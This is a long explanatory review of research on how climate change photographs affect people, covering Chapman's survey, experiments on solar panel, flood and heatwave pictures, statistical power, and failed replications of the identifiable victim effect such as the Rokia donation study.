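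Pictures of a single person in trouble, such as a man caught in a flood in Pakistan, got the strongest reactions. "You don't need a lot of people to convey a message," one participant said. Few participants understood a picture of a Nigerian man looking into the camera and gesturing at a fire behind him, but many wanted to know what had happened.

But the picture of the man in the flood also left several people feeling that they could do nothing, because by now he would have either drowned or been rescued. A picture of a street wrecked by a typhoon prompted more ideas, and a couple of participants talked about volunteering, helping to clear up or donating. Both are impact images, so how helpless viewers feel may depend partly on whether they could still help with what the picture shows. This is only a guess, based on two pictures and a handful of remarks.

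The groups disagreed about whether damage close to home is more worrying. Nicholson-Cole had found in 2005 that local pictures upset people more because they could relate to them. Some of O'Neill and Hulme's participants, however, dismissed local icons because the harm would "only affect locals". Both views came up again in 2015. Some participants said a picture of a flooded British town made the problem feel immediate. Others were sure that the man standing knee-deep in the water would be fine because he had insurance. One participant thought it selfish for Westerners to feel sorrier for other Westerners.

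### The same pictures in a survey of 3,014 people

The researchers then showed a smaller selection to 1,001 people in the United States, 1,007 in the United Kingdom and 1,006 in Germany. A market research firm matched the samples to each country's census by region, age and sex, though it couldn't find enough people over 65. A computer randomly assigned each person to see six pictures of either the causes of climate change, its impacts or solutions to it. They answered the same questions after each picture.

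Chapman (2018), in *Three Investigations into the Dynamics and Implications of Identity-Protective Cognition*, his doctoral dissertation, gives the average scores:

| Question | Scale | Causes | Impacts | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the image make you feel? | −5 to +5 | −1.68 | −1.14 | +1.21 |
| Do you understand what it conveys? | 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.55 |
| Do you want to find out more? | 1 to 4 | 2.53 | 2.67 | 2.42 |
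| Would you share it? | 1 to 5 | 3.22 | 3.40 | 3.09 |
| Do you want to change your behaviour? | 1 to 5 | 3.17 | 3.36 | 2.98 |
| Are you more supportive of climate policy? | 1 to 7 | 4.65 | 4.84 | 4.36 |

Solutions images were the only ones that made people feel good on average, and they scored lowest on everything else. The type of picture accounts for 33 per cent of the variation between people in how they felt, but only 2.4 per cent of the variation in whether they wanted to change their behaviour. If the behaviour scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw impacts will score higher than a randomly chosen person who saw solutions about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the type of picture made no difference.

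This seems to contradict the sorting studies, in which solar panels made people feel able to act, but the survey asked whether people wanted to change what they do, not whether they felt able to. Someone may feel able to act and still leave it to others. Chapman similarly suggests that pictures of individuals taking action may have left viewers thinking that they no longer needed to, because others were doing it.

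The low average for the "solutions" set is also partly due to low scores for politicians and a protester. Two of its six pictures showed the viewer's national leader and the man with the blue-painted face, neither of whom was fitting or building anything. In Corner and colleagues' ranking of all 24 pictures by how much people wanted to change their behaviour, Barack Obama and David Cameron came last, Merkel nineteenth and the blue face twenty-first. The children with their solar panels came sixth, and panels on a roof ninth. A campaigner who used the average as a reason to avoid solar panels would be misreading it.

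People who were more sceptical about climate change had less wish to change their behaviour when they saw pictures of its causes or impacts. This gap nearly disappeared for pictures of solutions, but Chapman's analysis suggests that this was because people who accepted climate change were less motivated, not because sceptics were more motivated. He writes that solutions images "decreased" engagement among those who accepted it. Nobody in the survey saw neutral pictures or no pictures, though, so the results only show that these people were less engaged by pictures of solutions than by pictures of causes or impacts.

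### Why the survey and the groups disagree

The polar bear that irritated people in London and Berlin ranked first among the survey's 24 pictures, both for how well people understood it and for how much it made them want to change their behaviour. The groups' favourites ranked much lower on behaviour, with the man in the Pakistani flood fourteenth and the man with the loft insulation eighteenth. The groups and the survey gave similar results for politicians and the face-painted protester.

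Chapman suggests two reasons. People in the groups had time to think and explain themselves, while survey respondents reacted quickly to a few fixed questions. Survey respondents also saw the pictures one at a time and alone, while people in the groups saw them in sets and with other people.

The polar bear may do better in surveys than in discussion groups because survey ratings reflect what the picture means to people, while group discussion also brings out how tired of it they are. The groups also saw the bear among other clichés, minutes after naming it themselves as the obvious picture, which would make anyone more aware of how often they had seen it.

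Recognition probably matters too. In the survey, people who said they understood the pictures well also tended to say they wanted to change their behaviour, with a correlation of about 0.6. Most people recognise a bear on melting ice as a picture about climate change, but the photograph of the man in the water had no caption and could have shown any flood in any year. When respondents were asked whether it made them want to reduce their impact on the environment, they may well have wondered what their impact had to do with him. A caption might have moved the photograph up the ranking, but the survey didn't test captions.

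People's feelings hardly predicted their motivation, with a correlation of only 0.06. Emotion may still matter, because the scale ran from very negative to very positive. A person appalled by a flood and a person delighted by solar panels would be at opposite ends even if both wanted to act. The most upsetting picture, of smokestacks, came second for the wish to change behaviour, and the most cheering one, of the schoolchildren, came sixth.

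Survey respondents also favoured pictures of local damage more clearly than the groups did. The picture of the German flood ranked third for making people want to change their behaviour and the American one fifth, both well ahead of the one from Pakistan, while the British one ranked tenth. Nationality partly explains the order of the three local floods, since only Germans saw the German picture, and Germans gave higher scores on this question in general, averaging 3.33 against 2.95 in Britain.

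### What a small sample can support

The sorting studies cannot show how many people hold a view. Agreement among 75 volunteers about a picture shows that the view exists and that people in three countries reach it independently, but not that most Germans or Austrians share it. The discussion groups cannot show this either. Their 32 participants talked in four groups, and once one person has called a picture fake, the others look for signs that it is, so the results are closer to four opinions than to 32 separate ones. But the groups can show the reasons behind people's reactions. A score of 3 out of 5 for the picture of the school solar panels would not have revealed that it made people think of advertising.

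The survey is better evidence of what the British, American or German public thinks, though its samples came from online panels of people who are paid to answer questions, and it recorded what they said they wanted to do, not what they did. Its weakness is the small number of pictures. More than 3,000 people took part, but each saw only six pictures, and all the researchers' conclusions about impacts or solutions in general rest on eight pictures of each. Three of each eight were national versions of the same scene or subject. Surveying 3,000 more people would make the scores for these pictures more precise, but it would not show how far those scores apply to other photographs of floods or solar panels.

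## Experiments on pictures of damage and of solutions

People who often see photographs of floods may worry more about climate change than people who seldom do. The photographs could be the reason, but worried people also read more about the subject and so see more of them. An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random which picture each person sees. With several hundred people split into two groups, each group has a similar mix of worriers and sceptics, and of people in good and bad moods, so on average the groups differ only in the picture they saw. Any difference between their answers comes from the picture or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

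The sorting studies and Chapman and colleagues' survey could not measure a picture's effect in this way, because none of them included a group that saw no picture.

### Solar panels beside a news story

In a 2015 experiment, Sol Hart of the University of Michigan and Lauren Feldman of Rutgers University had 1,575 American adults read a mock news story about climate change online. The text covered the impacts of climate change, the actions people could take against it, or both. It appeared with a picture of a flood seen from the air, smokestacks at a power station, workers fitting solar panels to a house, or a climate march, or with no picture. The three texts and five picture options made 15 versions, so about 105 people read each one. Because every picture appeared with all three texts, the researchers could compare about 315 people who saw a given picture with about 315 who saw none.

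The university announced the results in *Images in climate change stories spur readers to action* (2016). People who saw the solar panels were more likely than people who saw no picture to feel that they could do something about climate change, and this feeling was associated with stronger intentions to save energy and take part in politics. The pictures of the flood, the smokestacks and the march did not strengthen this feeling, but text about action did, compared with text about impacts alone. Hart and Feldman also asked how important people thought the issue was, and the university reported no picture that changed their answers.

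Feldman and Hart (2018) then published an analysis of hope, fear and anger. It has the same number of participants, the same 15 versions and the same four pictures as the first paper, so the two almost certainly describe one experiment, and the second isn't independent support for the first. The researchers were surprised that the pictures did so little, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *New Study Reveals Journalists Have a Hand in Controlling Public Engagement* (2017). Only the picture of solar panels had a significant effect on any emotion. It made people more hopeful than the story without a picture did. The text had more consistent effects. Text about action raised hope and lowered fear, and text solely about action also lowered anger.

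Participants also rated their support for six climate policies. Conservatives who felt more fear supported the policies more, while fear made no difference among liberals. Hope went with more support among conservatives and, marginally, among liberals. Anger went with less support among conservatives and more among liberals, so it drove the two groups further apart. (In their abstract, Feldman and Hart put this more broadly, with hope and fear raising support across all ideological groups.)

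This part of the analysis is weaker than the rest because the computer could assign people to stories but not to emotions. Someone who feels hopeful after reading about clean energy may have supported it all along, and someone who feels able to act may already have intended to. The experiment gives good evidence that a picture of solar panels makes people feel more hopeful and capable, but only suggestive evidence about how those feelings affect their support for clean energy or their intention to act.

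Other research on fear is inconclusive. *Can you picture it?* (Troy, Norman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed experiments on climate messages and found that in some, frightening or pessimistic messages raised people's intentions to act, while in others neither threatening nor hopeful messages had much effect. It concluded that calling either fear or hope always good or always bad would be a gross oversimplification.

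### How small an effect an experiment can detect

The flood, smokestack and march pictures may have had no effect in 2015, or one too small to detect with groups of 315 people. The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent.

The experiments measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a picture that raises the average answer by 5 points has an effect of 0.2.

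Take two groups of 200 people. Even if the picture does nothing, luck will make the two averages differ, typically by about:

√(2 ÷ 200) = 0.10 standard deviations

By convention a gap counts as significant once it reaches 1.96 times this figure, here 0.196, because luck alone produces a gap that large only about one time in twenty. A picture whose true effect was exactly 0.196 would pass that bar only half the time, since luck pushes the measured gap down as often as up. To pass it in four experiments out of five, the true effect has to be higher by another 0.84 times the typical gap:

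smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.10 = 0.28

The same formula can be turned round to give the number of people needed:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 therefore takes about 1,570 people in each group. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen viewer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-viewer, again assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

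| True effect (standard deviations) | People needed per group | Chance that a viewer outscores a non-viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 64% |
| 0.28 | 200 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 393 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 53% |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 51% |

With 315 people a group, Hart and Feldman could reliably detect effects of 0.22 or more. If the flood picture raised the feeling that climate change is important by 0.1, an experiment of this size would miss it about three times in four. We can reasonably conclude that the flood, smokestack and march pictures had no large effect, but they may have had small ones.

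Low power also tends to exaggerate the effects that reach significance. In a simple comparison of two groups of 315, a gap has to be about 0.16 to count as significant. If the true effect of the solar panel pictures were 0.1, it could have reached significance only if chance made it look larger. So the effect in the sample was probably at least 0.16, which is small, and the true effect may well be smaller.

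### Flooded houses in a larger sample

In 2023, Hart, Feldman and three colleagues published a much larger test, with 4,408 American adults. Peters (2024) describes the design in *Analyzing impact of climate flooding images and political cues in news coverage*. Participants read a news article about flooding with a photograph of a flooded house, a map of flood risk, or no image. Some versions also reported that Democrats and Republicans, either among the public or in Congress, disagreed about whether climate change was linked to flooding.

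If the researchers divided people evenly, about 1,470 saw each image option, enough to detect effects of about 0.10. The photograph made flooding seem more threatening than the article alone did. The map made no difference, and Feldman suspects that people find such maps hard to interpret. Mentioning the party quarrel made flooding seem less threatening, whichever group the article said was quarrelling.

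None of this changed how threatening people found climate change itself, their belief that people can tackle the problem together, or their intentions to take political action on it. The researchers did calculate an indirect effect, in which the photograph raised the perceived threat of floods, which in turn raised intentions. Like the 2015 results for emotions, this depends on a link that nobody randomised. Feldman called the effects "small overall", and the gap between liberals and conservatives was as wide with pictures as without.

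Feldman thinks politics has fixed people's views of climate change more firmly than their views of floods. The photograph may also have failed to change views of climate change because it showed a flood and not its cause.

### What Google shows in 49 countries

In *Internet image search outputs propagate climate change sentiment and impact policy support* (2024), Berkebile-Weinberg, Gao and colleagues tested whole sets of pictures instead of single ones. They collected the results that Google Images returned in 49 countries for terms such as "climate change" and "global warming". According to Columbia Business School, they used software that made each search appear to come from the country in question, and a private browser so that past searches would not affect the results. Then 383 people rated how strongly the pictures affected them emotionally.

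The pictures were more stirring in countries where more people told the Gallup World Poll that they were concerned about climate change. They were no more stirring in countries that climate change had affected more badly. In Argentina, where concern is high, the top results were likely to include burning homes, according to Stanford University. In Estonia, where concern is relatively low, people were more likely to see icebergs, polar bears and scientific charts. The Amsterdam summer school project, which had compared only six countries, found Google's results strikingly similar. Both findings can be true, because countries can share a lot of stock art and still differ in the rest.

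In the second part, the researchers randomly assigned 899 new participants to see pictures from either high-concern or low-concern countries. Those who saw the high-concern pictures became more concerned about climate change, more supportive of climate policy, and more inclined to take steps such as buying an electric car or installing solar panels. According to Columbia, this held after the researchers controlled for participants' political views. This check is reassuring but not essential, since random assignment should already have spread liberals and conservatives evenly between the groups.

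With about 450 people in each group, even a gap of roughly 0.13 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so these effects may also be modest. No group saw neutral pictures or went without pictures, so campaigners can't tell whether the burning homes raised concern or the charts and icebergs lowered it.

Berkebile-Weinberg told Stanford that the result suggests pictures "depicting objective reality" can change how people feel. But his examples of pictures from high-concern countries were a planet in flames and a tree with one green half and one dead half, and neither depicts reality. The experiment is better evidence that dramatic pictures change how people feel than that accurate ones do.

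He and his colleagues suggest a cycle in which concerned countries get stirring pictures and the pictures make people more concerned. Experiments support only the second half. The evidence for the first half is a correlation between national concern and Google's results across 49 countries, which could arise because websites in worried countries publish more alarming pictures. Neither part of the research tests whether a rise in concern changes what Google shows.

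### Cheerful pictures of a heatwave

During the European heatwaves of 2019, the most common news pictures showed people having fun in or near water. *Positive images of heat waves reduce worry about extreme heat*, by Mosallaei, Thomas-Walters and colleagues at Rutgers and Yale, reports a later experiment that tested the effect of such pictures on 3,960 American adults. The researchers paired a randomly chosen picture with a message about the dangers of extreme heat and how climate change had made it much more likely. Positive pictures showed people at the beach or in a swimming pool, neutral ones showed people walking in the sun or sitting under an umbrella, and negative ones showed people with signs of heat exhaustion. According to Rutgers University, the message and picture looked like an Instagram news post, and there were three pictures of each type so that the result would not depend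 on one face or colour scheme.

With a neutral or negative picture, the message made people more worried about heatwaves and more convinced that climate change was making them worse. With a cheerful picture, it had no significant effect on either. The pattern was similar for people of different political affiliations. People who had never been through a heatwave were more affected by the pictures than people who had. The pictures didn't affect whether people said they would share the post.

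The message worked with a neutral photograph of someone with an umbrella, so an editor who wants to avoid undermining a heat warning doesn't need a picture of a collapsed pensioner. Leaving out pictures of bathers may be enough.

If a message has a significant effect with one picture but not with another, the two effects may still differ only slightly, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it. With around a thousand people or more in each group, even a gap of less than 0.1 counts as significant. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before they collected the data. This limits their freedom to pick out flattering comparisons afterwards, but a significant effect may still be too small to matter to a health agency.

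Some of the negative pictures also worked much better than others. This supports the caution about Chapman's survey, in which six or eight photographs represented all pictures of solutions. Testing three photographs of heat exhaustion is better than testing one, but a fourth could still have a different effect.

### Abstract pictures and pictures in a row

Critics of polar bear pictures often say that climate change feels far away and that concrete, local pictures would make it feel closer. In *Visualizing Climate Change* (2025), Ran Duan tested a version of this idea by showing 416 American adults either ten concrete or ten abstract pictures, all with captions. The concrete pictures showed events such as floods and wildfires, with human victims, names and American locations. The abstract ones showed slow processes such as gradual temperature change, without those details.

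The pictures expected to do better did so only among some people. Abstract pictures went with stronger intentions to act among people who felt personally vulnerable to climate change, while concrete ones did better among people who felt less vulnerable. Abstract pictures also did better among people who cared more about whether an action was worth taking, and concrete ones among people who cared more about whether it was easy. How able people felt to cope with climate change predicted their intentions about equally well whichever pictures they saw.

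These results are less reliable than they look. Participants answered the questions about vulnerability after seeing the pictures, so the pictures may have changed their answers, and random assignment can't correct for that. Duan describes the effects as large, citing partial eta squared values of up to 0.12 and one of −0.10. Partial eta squared is a share of variation, so it can't be negative. The figures look like partial correlations, and a correlation of 0.12 accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation. In the regression models, the first set of combined effects explained a further 0.3 per cent of the variation in how distant climate change felt, and a related set explained 0.8 per cent of the variation in intentions.

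The sample is also small for the purpose. If the groups were equal, each had 208 people, which is about enough to detect a simple difference of 0.28. Detecting that a picture works differently on two halves of the audience takes about four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size. In a pretest with 155 people, the abstract pictures shifted people towards abstract thinking by only 0.27, which is not significant on the usual two-sided test. Duan's study is a reason to doubt that concrete pictures always work better, but its evidence is too weak for a campaigner to use in deciding which picture to show to whom.

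People usually see climate pictures one after another, in a feed or a news bulletin. Karlsson-Larsson, Asutay and Västfjäll (2026), in *Affective integration in climate change communication*, studied the effect of changing the order. They showed 464 Americans 12 sequences, each with a wildfire, a healthy forest and someone doing something good for the environment, such as recycling, with each picture on screen for six seconds. After each sequence, participants rated how they felt and how willing they were to adopt the behaviour they had seen, both out of 100.

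In a separate test, 200 other people had rated the pictures one at a time on a scale from negative to positive. The wildfires averaged 27, the forests 79 and the green behaviours about 65. In the sequences, people felt best when the forest came last, with an average of 69, and worst when the wildfire came last, with 63, a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that each step back from the end of the sequence cut a picture's influence on people's feelings by 29 per cent.

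Willingness to act was almost the same in both orders, at 74.1 out of 100 with the forest last and 73.9 with the wildfire last. This null result is informative because each person went through every order several times, so differences between people mostly cancelled out. The range of uncertainty around the 0.2-point difference reaches no further than about 1.4 points, or 0.05 standard deviations. Willingness varied far more with the action people were asked to take, averaging 84 for recycling and 61 for switching to public transport.

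Karlsson-Larsson and colleagues still report that order affected willingness indirectly, through people's feelings. They estimate this effect at 0.9 points, which again assumes that feelings caused willingness. The experiment also can't show the effect of including a wildfire picture, because every sequence contained one.

### How much the best-known messages achieve

These effects look small beside campaigners' hopes for pictures, but they are similar to the effects of carefully chosen words. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, including Hart, 2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. In a registered report, the journal accepts the study plan before the researchers collect the data, so it can't reject the paper for a dull result and the researchers can't quietly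 change the question.

Six of the ten messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. No message increased donations to environmental causes. The messages, including those meant for one side, worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans. Before the main study, the team tried to replicate three highly cited strategies on 3,216 people and found limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone. Published effects often shrink like this when researchers repeat a study with more people, and no one has yet tested the picture experiments this way.

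Most of the ratings in the sequence study had a standard deviation of roughly 25 points on a 100-point scale. If attitudes vary that much, a change of 1 to 4 points is an effect of 0.04 to 0.16 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.16 takes about 600 people per group, and detecting one of 0.04 takes nearly 10,000, far more than any of the picture experiments had. A photograph beside a news story could be as persuasive as some of the best-known climate messages and still show no detectable effect in an experiment with 300 people per group.

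The picture experiments all recorded what people said they felt, believed, supported or would do. Voelkel and colleagues measured donations, which cost people money, and found that the effect disappeared.

### Why sorting and experiments disagree

In the sorting studies, people consistently ranked pictures of floods and melting ice as making climate change feel important, and pictures of solar panels as making them feel able to act. In the experiments, pictures of solar panels did raise this sense of self-efficacy, but a picture of a flooded house did not change people's view of climate change. No experiment discussed here has found that flood pictures lower self-efficacy, though many researchers believe the sorting studies showed this. Karlsson-Larsson and colleagues, for example, write that the 2013 sorting study showed that pictures of consequences "decreased self-efficacy".

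Part of the explanation is that participants answer different questions in the two methods. In the sort, they judge whether a picture makes climate change feel important. In an experiment, they say how important climate change is, without being asked about the picture. Someone who already cares about climate change can honestly put the flood picture at the top of the grid, even if seeing it doesn't change how important she says climate change is.

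The grid also makes small differences look large. Suppose a woman's confidence that she can do something about climate change would be 50 out of 100 after reading a story with no picture, 49 with a flood picture, and 52 with a picture of solar panels. When she sorts the pictures side by side, she still puts the panels at the top of the grid and the flood at the bottom. If 30 people react as she does, the sorting study will show complete agreement.

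It would be hard to detect any effect in an experiment on people just like her. The panels raise the average by 2 points, which is an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, since the standard deviation between people is 25 points. Detecting it takes about 2,450 people in each group, and with 315 a group the researchers would miss it five times out of six. Detecting the flood's 1-point drop would take nearly 10,000 a group. Both studies would describe the same people accurately, but a reader who compared them would think they contradicted each other.

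The effect of a picture also depends on the text around it. The sorting studies showed pictures without a story, so each picture had to convey the whole message. In Hart and Feldman's experiments, people read an article about climate change or flooding, so the picture could add only what the article left out. In the heatwave experiment, the pictures seem to have mattered most when they conflicted with the words.

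The sorting studies and the experiments therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Sorting is a good way to learn which of several pictures people find more worrying or more encouraging, and in the Google and heatwave experiments, too, pictures of harm generally left people more concerned than bland or cheerful ones did. But sorting doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter to an editor, and the experiments suggest that for one picture beside one story it is usually small.

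Experiments that show people a picture once may also miss the effect of seeing it repeatedly. The polar bear became a symbol over several years, through magazine covers, a film and frequent repetition, and most people had already learned whatever they were going to learn from it before they took an online survey. To test that kind of influence, researchers would have to show different groups different pictures for months or years and keep them from seeing other news.

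## Experiments on animals, faces and single victims

Campaigners who want to replace photographs of polar bears usually want to show a person instead. The best-known research they can cite is on the identifiable victim effect, the claim that one specific sufferer moves people more than a number or a crowd does. The economist Thomas Schelling described an early version in 1968, writing that most of the anxiety and guilt people feel about a particular person's death disappears when the death is only a statistic.

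The effect concerns one victim compared with many, so it doesn't directly favour people over animals. The usual picture of a bear on a floe already shows a single victim. If the effect is real, that picture should draw a stronger response than a chart of bear numbers, and perhaps also than a photograph of a crowded evacuation centre. Researchers have hardly tested the separate claim that a human face draws a stronger response than a bear.

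### Why one sufferer might count for more

After a child known as Baby Jessica fell down a well in Texas in 1987, the public donated over $700,000. People also gave more than $48,000 to save a dog on a ship adrift near Hawaii. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) uses such cases to introduce two explanations.

One explanation for the concern that single victims attract is that people judge by proportions. Ten deaths seem terrible in a village of 200 but negligible in a country of many millions, because few people have a sense of whether ten is a lot. Baby Jessica was the only child in the well, so saving her meant saving everyone in danger.

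The other explanation is that a specific person triggers quick, automatic feelings, while statistics prompt slower, less emotional thinking. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The identified victim effect*, asked people how much they would give to help one critically ill child or a group of eight. A single child with a name and a face caused the most distress and drew the largest contributions. Identifying the eight children made essentially no difference.

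A name and a face also tell donors something about the victim, though, and donors may be responding to that information. To rule this out, Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested appeals for Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for families in need, without identifying the family. Some people read that the family "has been selected" and others that it "will be selected". People gave more when the charity had already chosen the family.

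If that result holds up, it is awkward for climate campaigners. A photograph can only show people already hit by a flood or drought, and most of the people later warming will harm are still in the "will be selected" group.

### The girl from Mali

In the most famous demonstration, Small and her colleagues paid people on and around a university campus in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in a survey about technology, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One version listed facts about hunger in Africa, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi. The other had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and said that any donation would go to her. People put their donations in a sealed envelope.

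In the first study, people gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 when shown the facts. Small and her colleagues then tried to close the gap by having some donors first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In a later study, donors first answered arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby".

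| What donors did before reading the letter | Gave to Rokia | Gave after reading the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Read a lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Answered questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Answered arithmetic questions | $1.19 | $1.54 |

Thinking harder made people give less to Rokia and no more to the millions. The researchers had hoped that people might learn to value lives consistently, and people did so, but by giving little to everyone.

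A third version of the letter combined Rokia's picture and story with the facts about hunger. People gave $1.43, compared with $2.38 for Rokia alone and $1.14 for the facts alone, and the difference between $1.43 and $1.14 was not significant. This version matters most for news photographs, because a photograph of one flooded family beside an article full of figures is more like the combined letter than the letter about Rokia alone.

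The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the photograph, because Rokia's letter differed from the list of facts in its name, story, number of sufferers and promise about where the money would go. Nor did the researchers find direct evidence for the emotional explanation. People who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the facts, although feelings and donations were more closely linked in her group.

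### Smaller effects in later studies

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping, a small effect of about 0.1 standard deviations. The gap in Small and colleagues' first study was nearly 0.9 standard deviations, but each group had only about 30 people, and statistically significant results from groups that small tend to overstate the effect.

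Lee and Feeley found the effect reliable mainly when there was a single victim, or when the appeal asked for money and showed a photograph of a child in poverty who bore little responsibility for it. Rokia's letter met all of these conditions. A news picture of a middle-aged man outside his flooded house usually meets one or two.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the Rokia research and found no support for the effect. FORRT, a research network, lists the attempt as failed in the *Sympathy and callousness* entry of its atlas of replications. Identifying the victim accounted for 0.0 per cent of the variation between people, with an uncertainty range reaching 0.3 per cent. Lee and Feeley's average is 0.25 per cent, just inside that range. The two results are therefore compatible with an effect of about a tenth of a standard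 deviation or with none, but they are hard to reconcile with the doubling of donations that made Rokia famous.

Kogut and Ritov's result also failed to replicate. When researchers repeated the experiment's main comparison with 2,003 Americans, people were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

Defenders of the effect can reply that Small and her colleagues found it in three separate studies, with cash in the donors' hands. The effect also disappeared in their experiment when people learned about it, and charities have been sending letters like Rokia's for decades, so today's donors may recognize the tactic and be less moved by it. Even if this guess is right, it would not help a campaigner who has to persuade today's public.

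*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found in four studies that identifying victims stirred people's feelings but did not reliably raise donations. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of compassion fade (the tendency to help less as the number of victims grows), found nearly the reverse. Across 13,259 people, larger groups of victims got less help, but group size had no significant effect on how much empathy people felt. People instead seemed to expect less of a warm feeling from helping a large group, and to think their help would achieve less. Researchers still disagree about why a single victim would matter, which makes it harder to predict whether the effect carries over to a climate photograph.

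Some single photographs have clearly raised money. In September 2015, newspapers around the world printed a picture of the body of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee who had drowned. Migrant Offshore Aid Station, a charity that helps migrants at sea, recorded fifteen times its usual donations within 24 hours. There is no way to test what would have happened without the photograph, but the jump is too large and sudden to dismiss. This case is weak evidence about pictures of victims in general, because people remember the photograph for its unusual effect, and photographs of many other drowned refugees passed almost unnoticed.

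### One animal or many

In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (2013), Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues tested whether compassion fade also occurs with animals. They asked American students to help storks, polar bears or pandas, then asked whether the students considered themselves environmentalists.

In the stork study, a hurricane had destroyed the birds' breeding platforms, and students could help to replace 450 of them. Some read that there were 1,100 storks and others that there were 25,000, so the same help reached a larger or smaller share of the population. In the polar bear study, students imagined finding $10 and meeting a fundraiser, who showed them either one named bear or a montage of bears with facts about the whole population. The panda study used real money: students received $5 for another task and could give some of it to help one, two or eight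 pandas, each with a name, age and photograph.

| Average donation | Non-environmentalists | Environmentalists |
|---|---|---|
| Storks, 1,100 in all (imagined, up to $50) | $14.46 | $18.08 |
| Storks, 25,000 in all | $9.49 | $19.00 |
| One named polar bear (imagined, up to $10) | $6.21 | $6.73 |
| All polar bears | $4.64 | $6.97 |
| One panda (real money, up to $5) | $3.50 | $2.50 |
| Two pandas | $2.83 | $3.30 |
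| Eight pandas | $2.25 | $2.93 |

Only non-environmentalists gave less as the number of animals grew, as Markowitz and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that people who already care about wildlife see one bear as a reminder of a problem they know, while everyone else relies on their immediate impression of the request. If so, showing a single animal works best on the people campaigners find hardest to reach.

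The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from three matching studies. There was no significant effect of the numbers across all students in any of the three. The result depends on splitting the students by whether they called themselves environmentalists, which they were asked only after deciding what to give. Markowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the donation request may have changed the answers. In the panda study, 51 per cent called themselves environmentalists, compared with 32 and 36 per cent in the other two. Perhaps the students on campus that day were more environmentally minded, or perhaps giving $4 to help a panda made some of them see themselves as environmentalists.

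Most other tests with animals have found no advantage for a single victim. In *Supporting Conservation*, Thomas-Walters and Raihani (2016) found that messages with one wild animal victim raised no more money for a conservation organisation than messages with several.

These findings concern giving, but climate campaigners often want support for policies instead. In a 2011 experiment, Sol Hart described the harm climate change does either to one polar bear or to all of them. According to Markowitz and colleagues, people who read about all the bears supported climate policies more strongly. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports that in earlier research, single victims generally raised more sympathy and donations than groups did, but less support for policies. One plausible reason is that a single case prompts people to help that victim, while only a pattern gives them a reason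 to change a law. However, the paper's own two experiments, with 924 and 1,085 people, found no difference between one victim and many on feelings, helping or policy support.

### A person against an animal

No published experiment seems to give people the same climate story with a randomly assigned picture of either a person or an animal. Researchers who vary the victims usually change the number or identity of people, or of animals, without comparing the two. The closest study, *Testing the Identifiable Victim Effect With Both Animal and Human Victims* (Perrault, 2015), is about littering. Litter is much easier to photograph than climate change, since one picture can show both the rubbish and the creature tangled in it.

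A fair test wouldn't be difficult to design. Every reader could get the same story about a river drying up, with a photograph of a fisherman, one of an otter, or none. The researchers would need several photographs of each subject, and well over a thousand readers in each group to detect effects of the size Lee and Feeley found.

Until someone runs that experiment, the case for faces rests on less direct evidence. The 2015 discussion groups in London and Berlin reacted more strongly to climate photographs that showed one or two people, and to eye contact, but they included only 32 people. The charity experiments suggest that a photograph of a poor child may raise small gifts a little. The claim that a farmer's face will make readers think climate change more important, or support a carbon tax, extrapolates from those gifts, and Hart's result with the bears gives some reason to doubt it.

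Nearly all the behaviour in these studies also involves only a few dollars. Salazar, Monroe and colleagues tested how the framing of pictures affects engagement and action on environmental problems. Rademacher (2025), in *We Saw the Future and We Felt Something*, summarises their advice as showing negative futures to raise engagement and pledges. This advice is about whether a picture should be gloomy or hopeful, not whether it should show a bear, a person or neither.

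### Which pictures people connect with climate

Viewers may also not see what a picture of a person has to do with climate change. Lehman, Thompson and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Affective Images of Climate Change*. They searched Google for "climate change" on its own and with the words "causes", "solutions", "negative" and "positive", took the top 100 results from each search, and removed duplicates and artwork, which left 320 pictures. Then 67 students at Northern Michigan University rated each picture from 1 to 9 for how relevant it was to climate change, how calming or exciting it was, and how negative or positive it was.

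The 32 most relevant pictures mostly showed ice floes, polar bears, industrial smog and the aftermath of natural disasters. The top picture of all showed polar bears on small floes, although only three of the 32 had bears in them. The 32 least relevant mostly showed landscapes, buildings and people, and included a squirrel and Al Gore, who had shared a Nobel Peace Prize for his work on climate change. (Lehman and colleagues point out that the students, with an average age of 20, may not have recognised him.)

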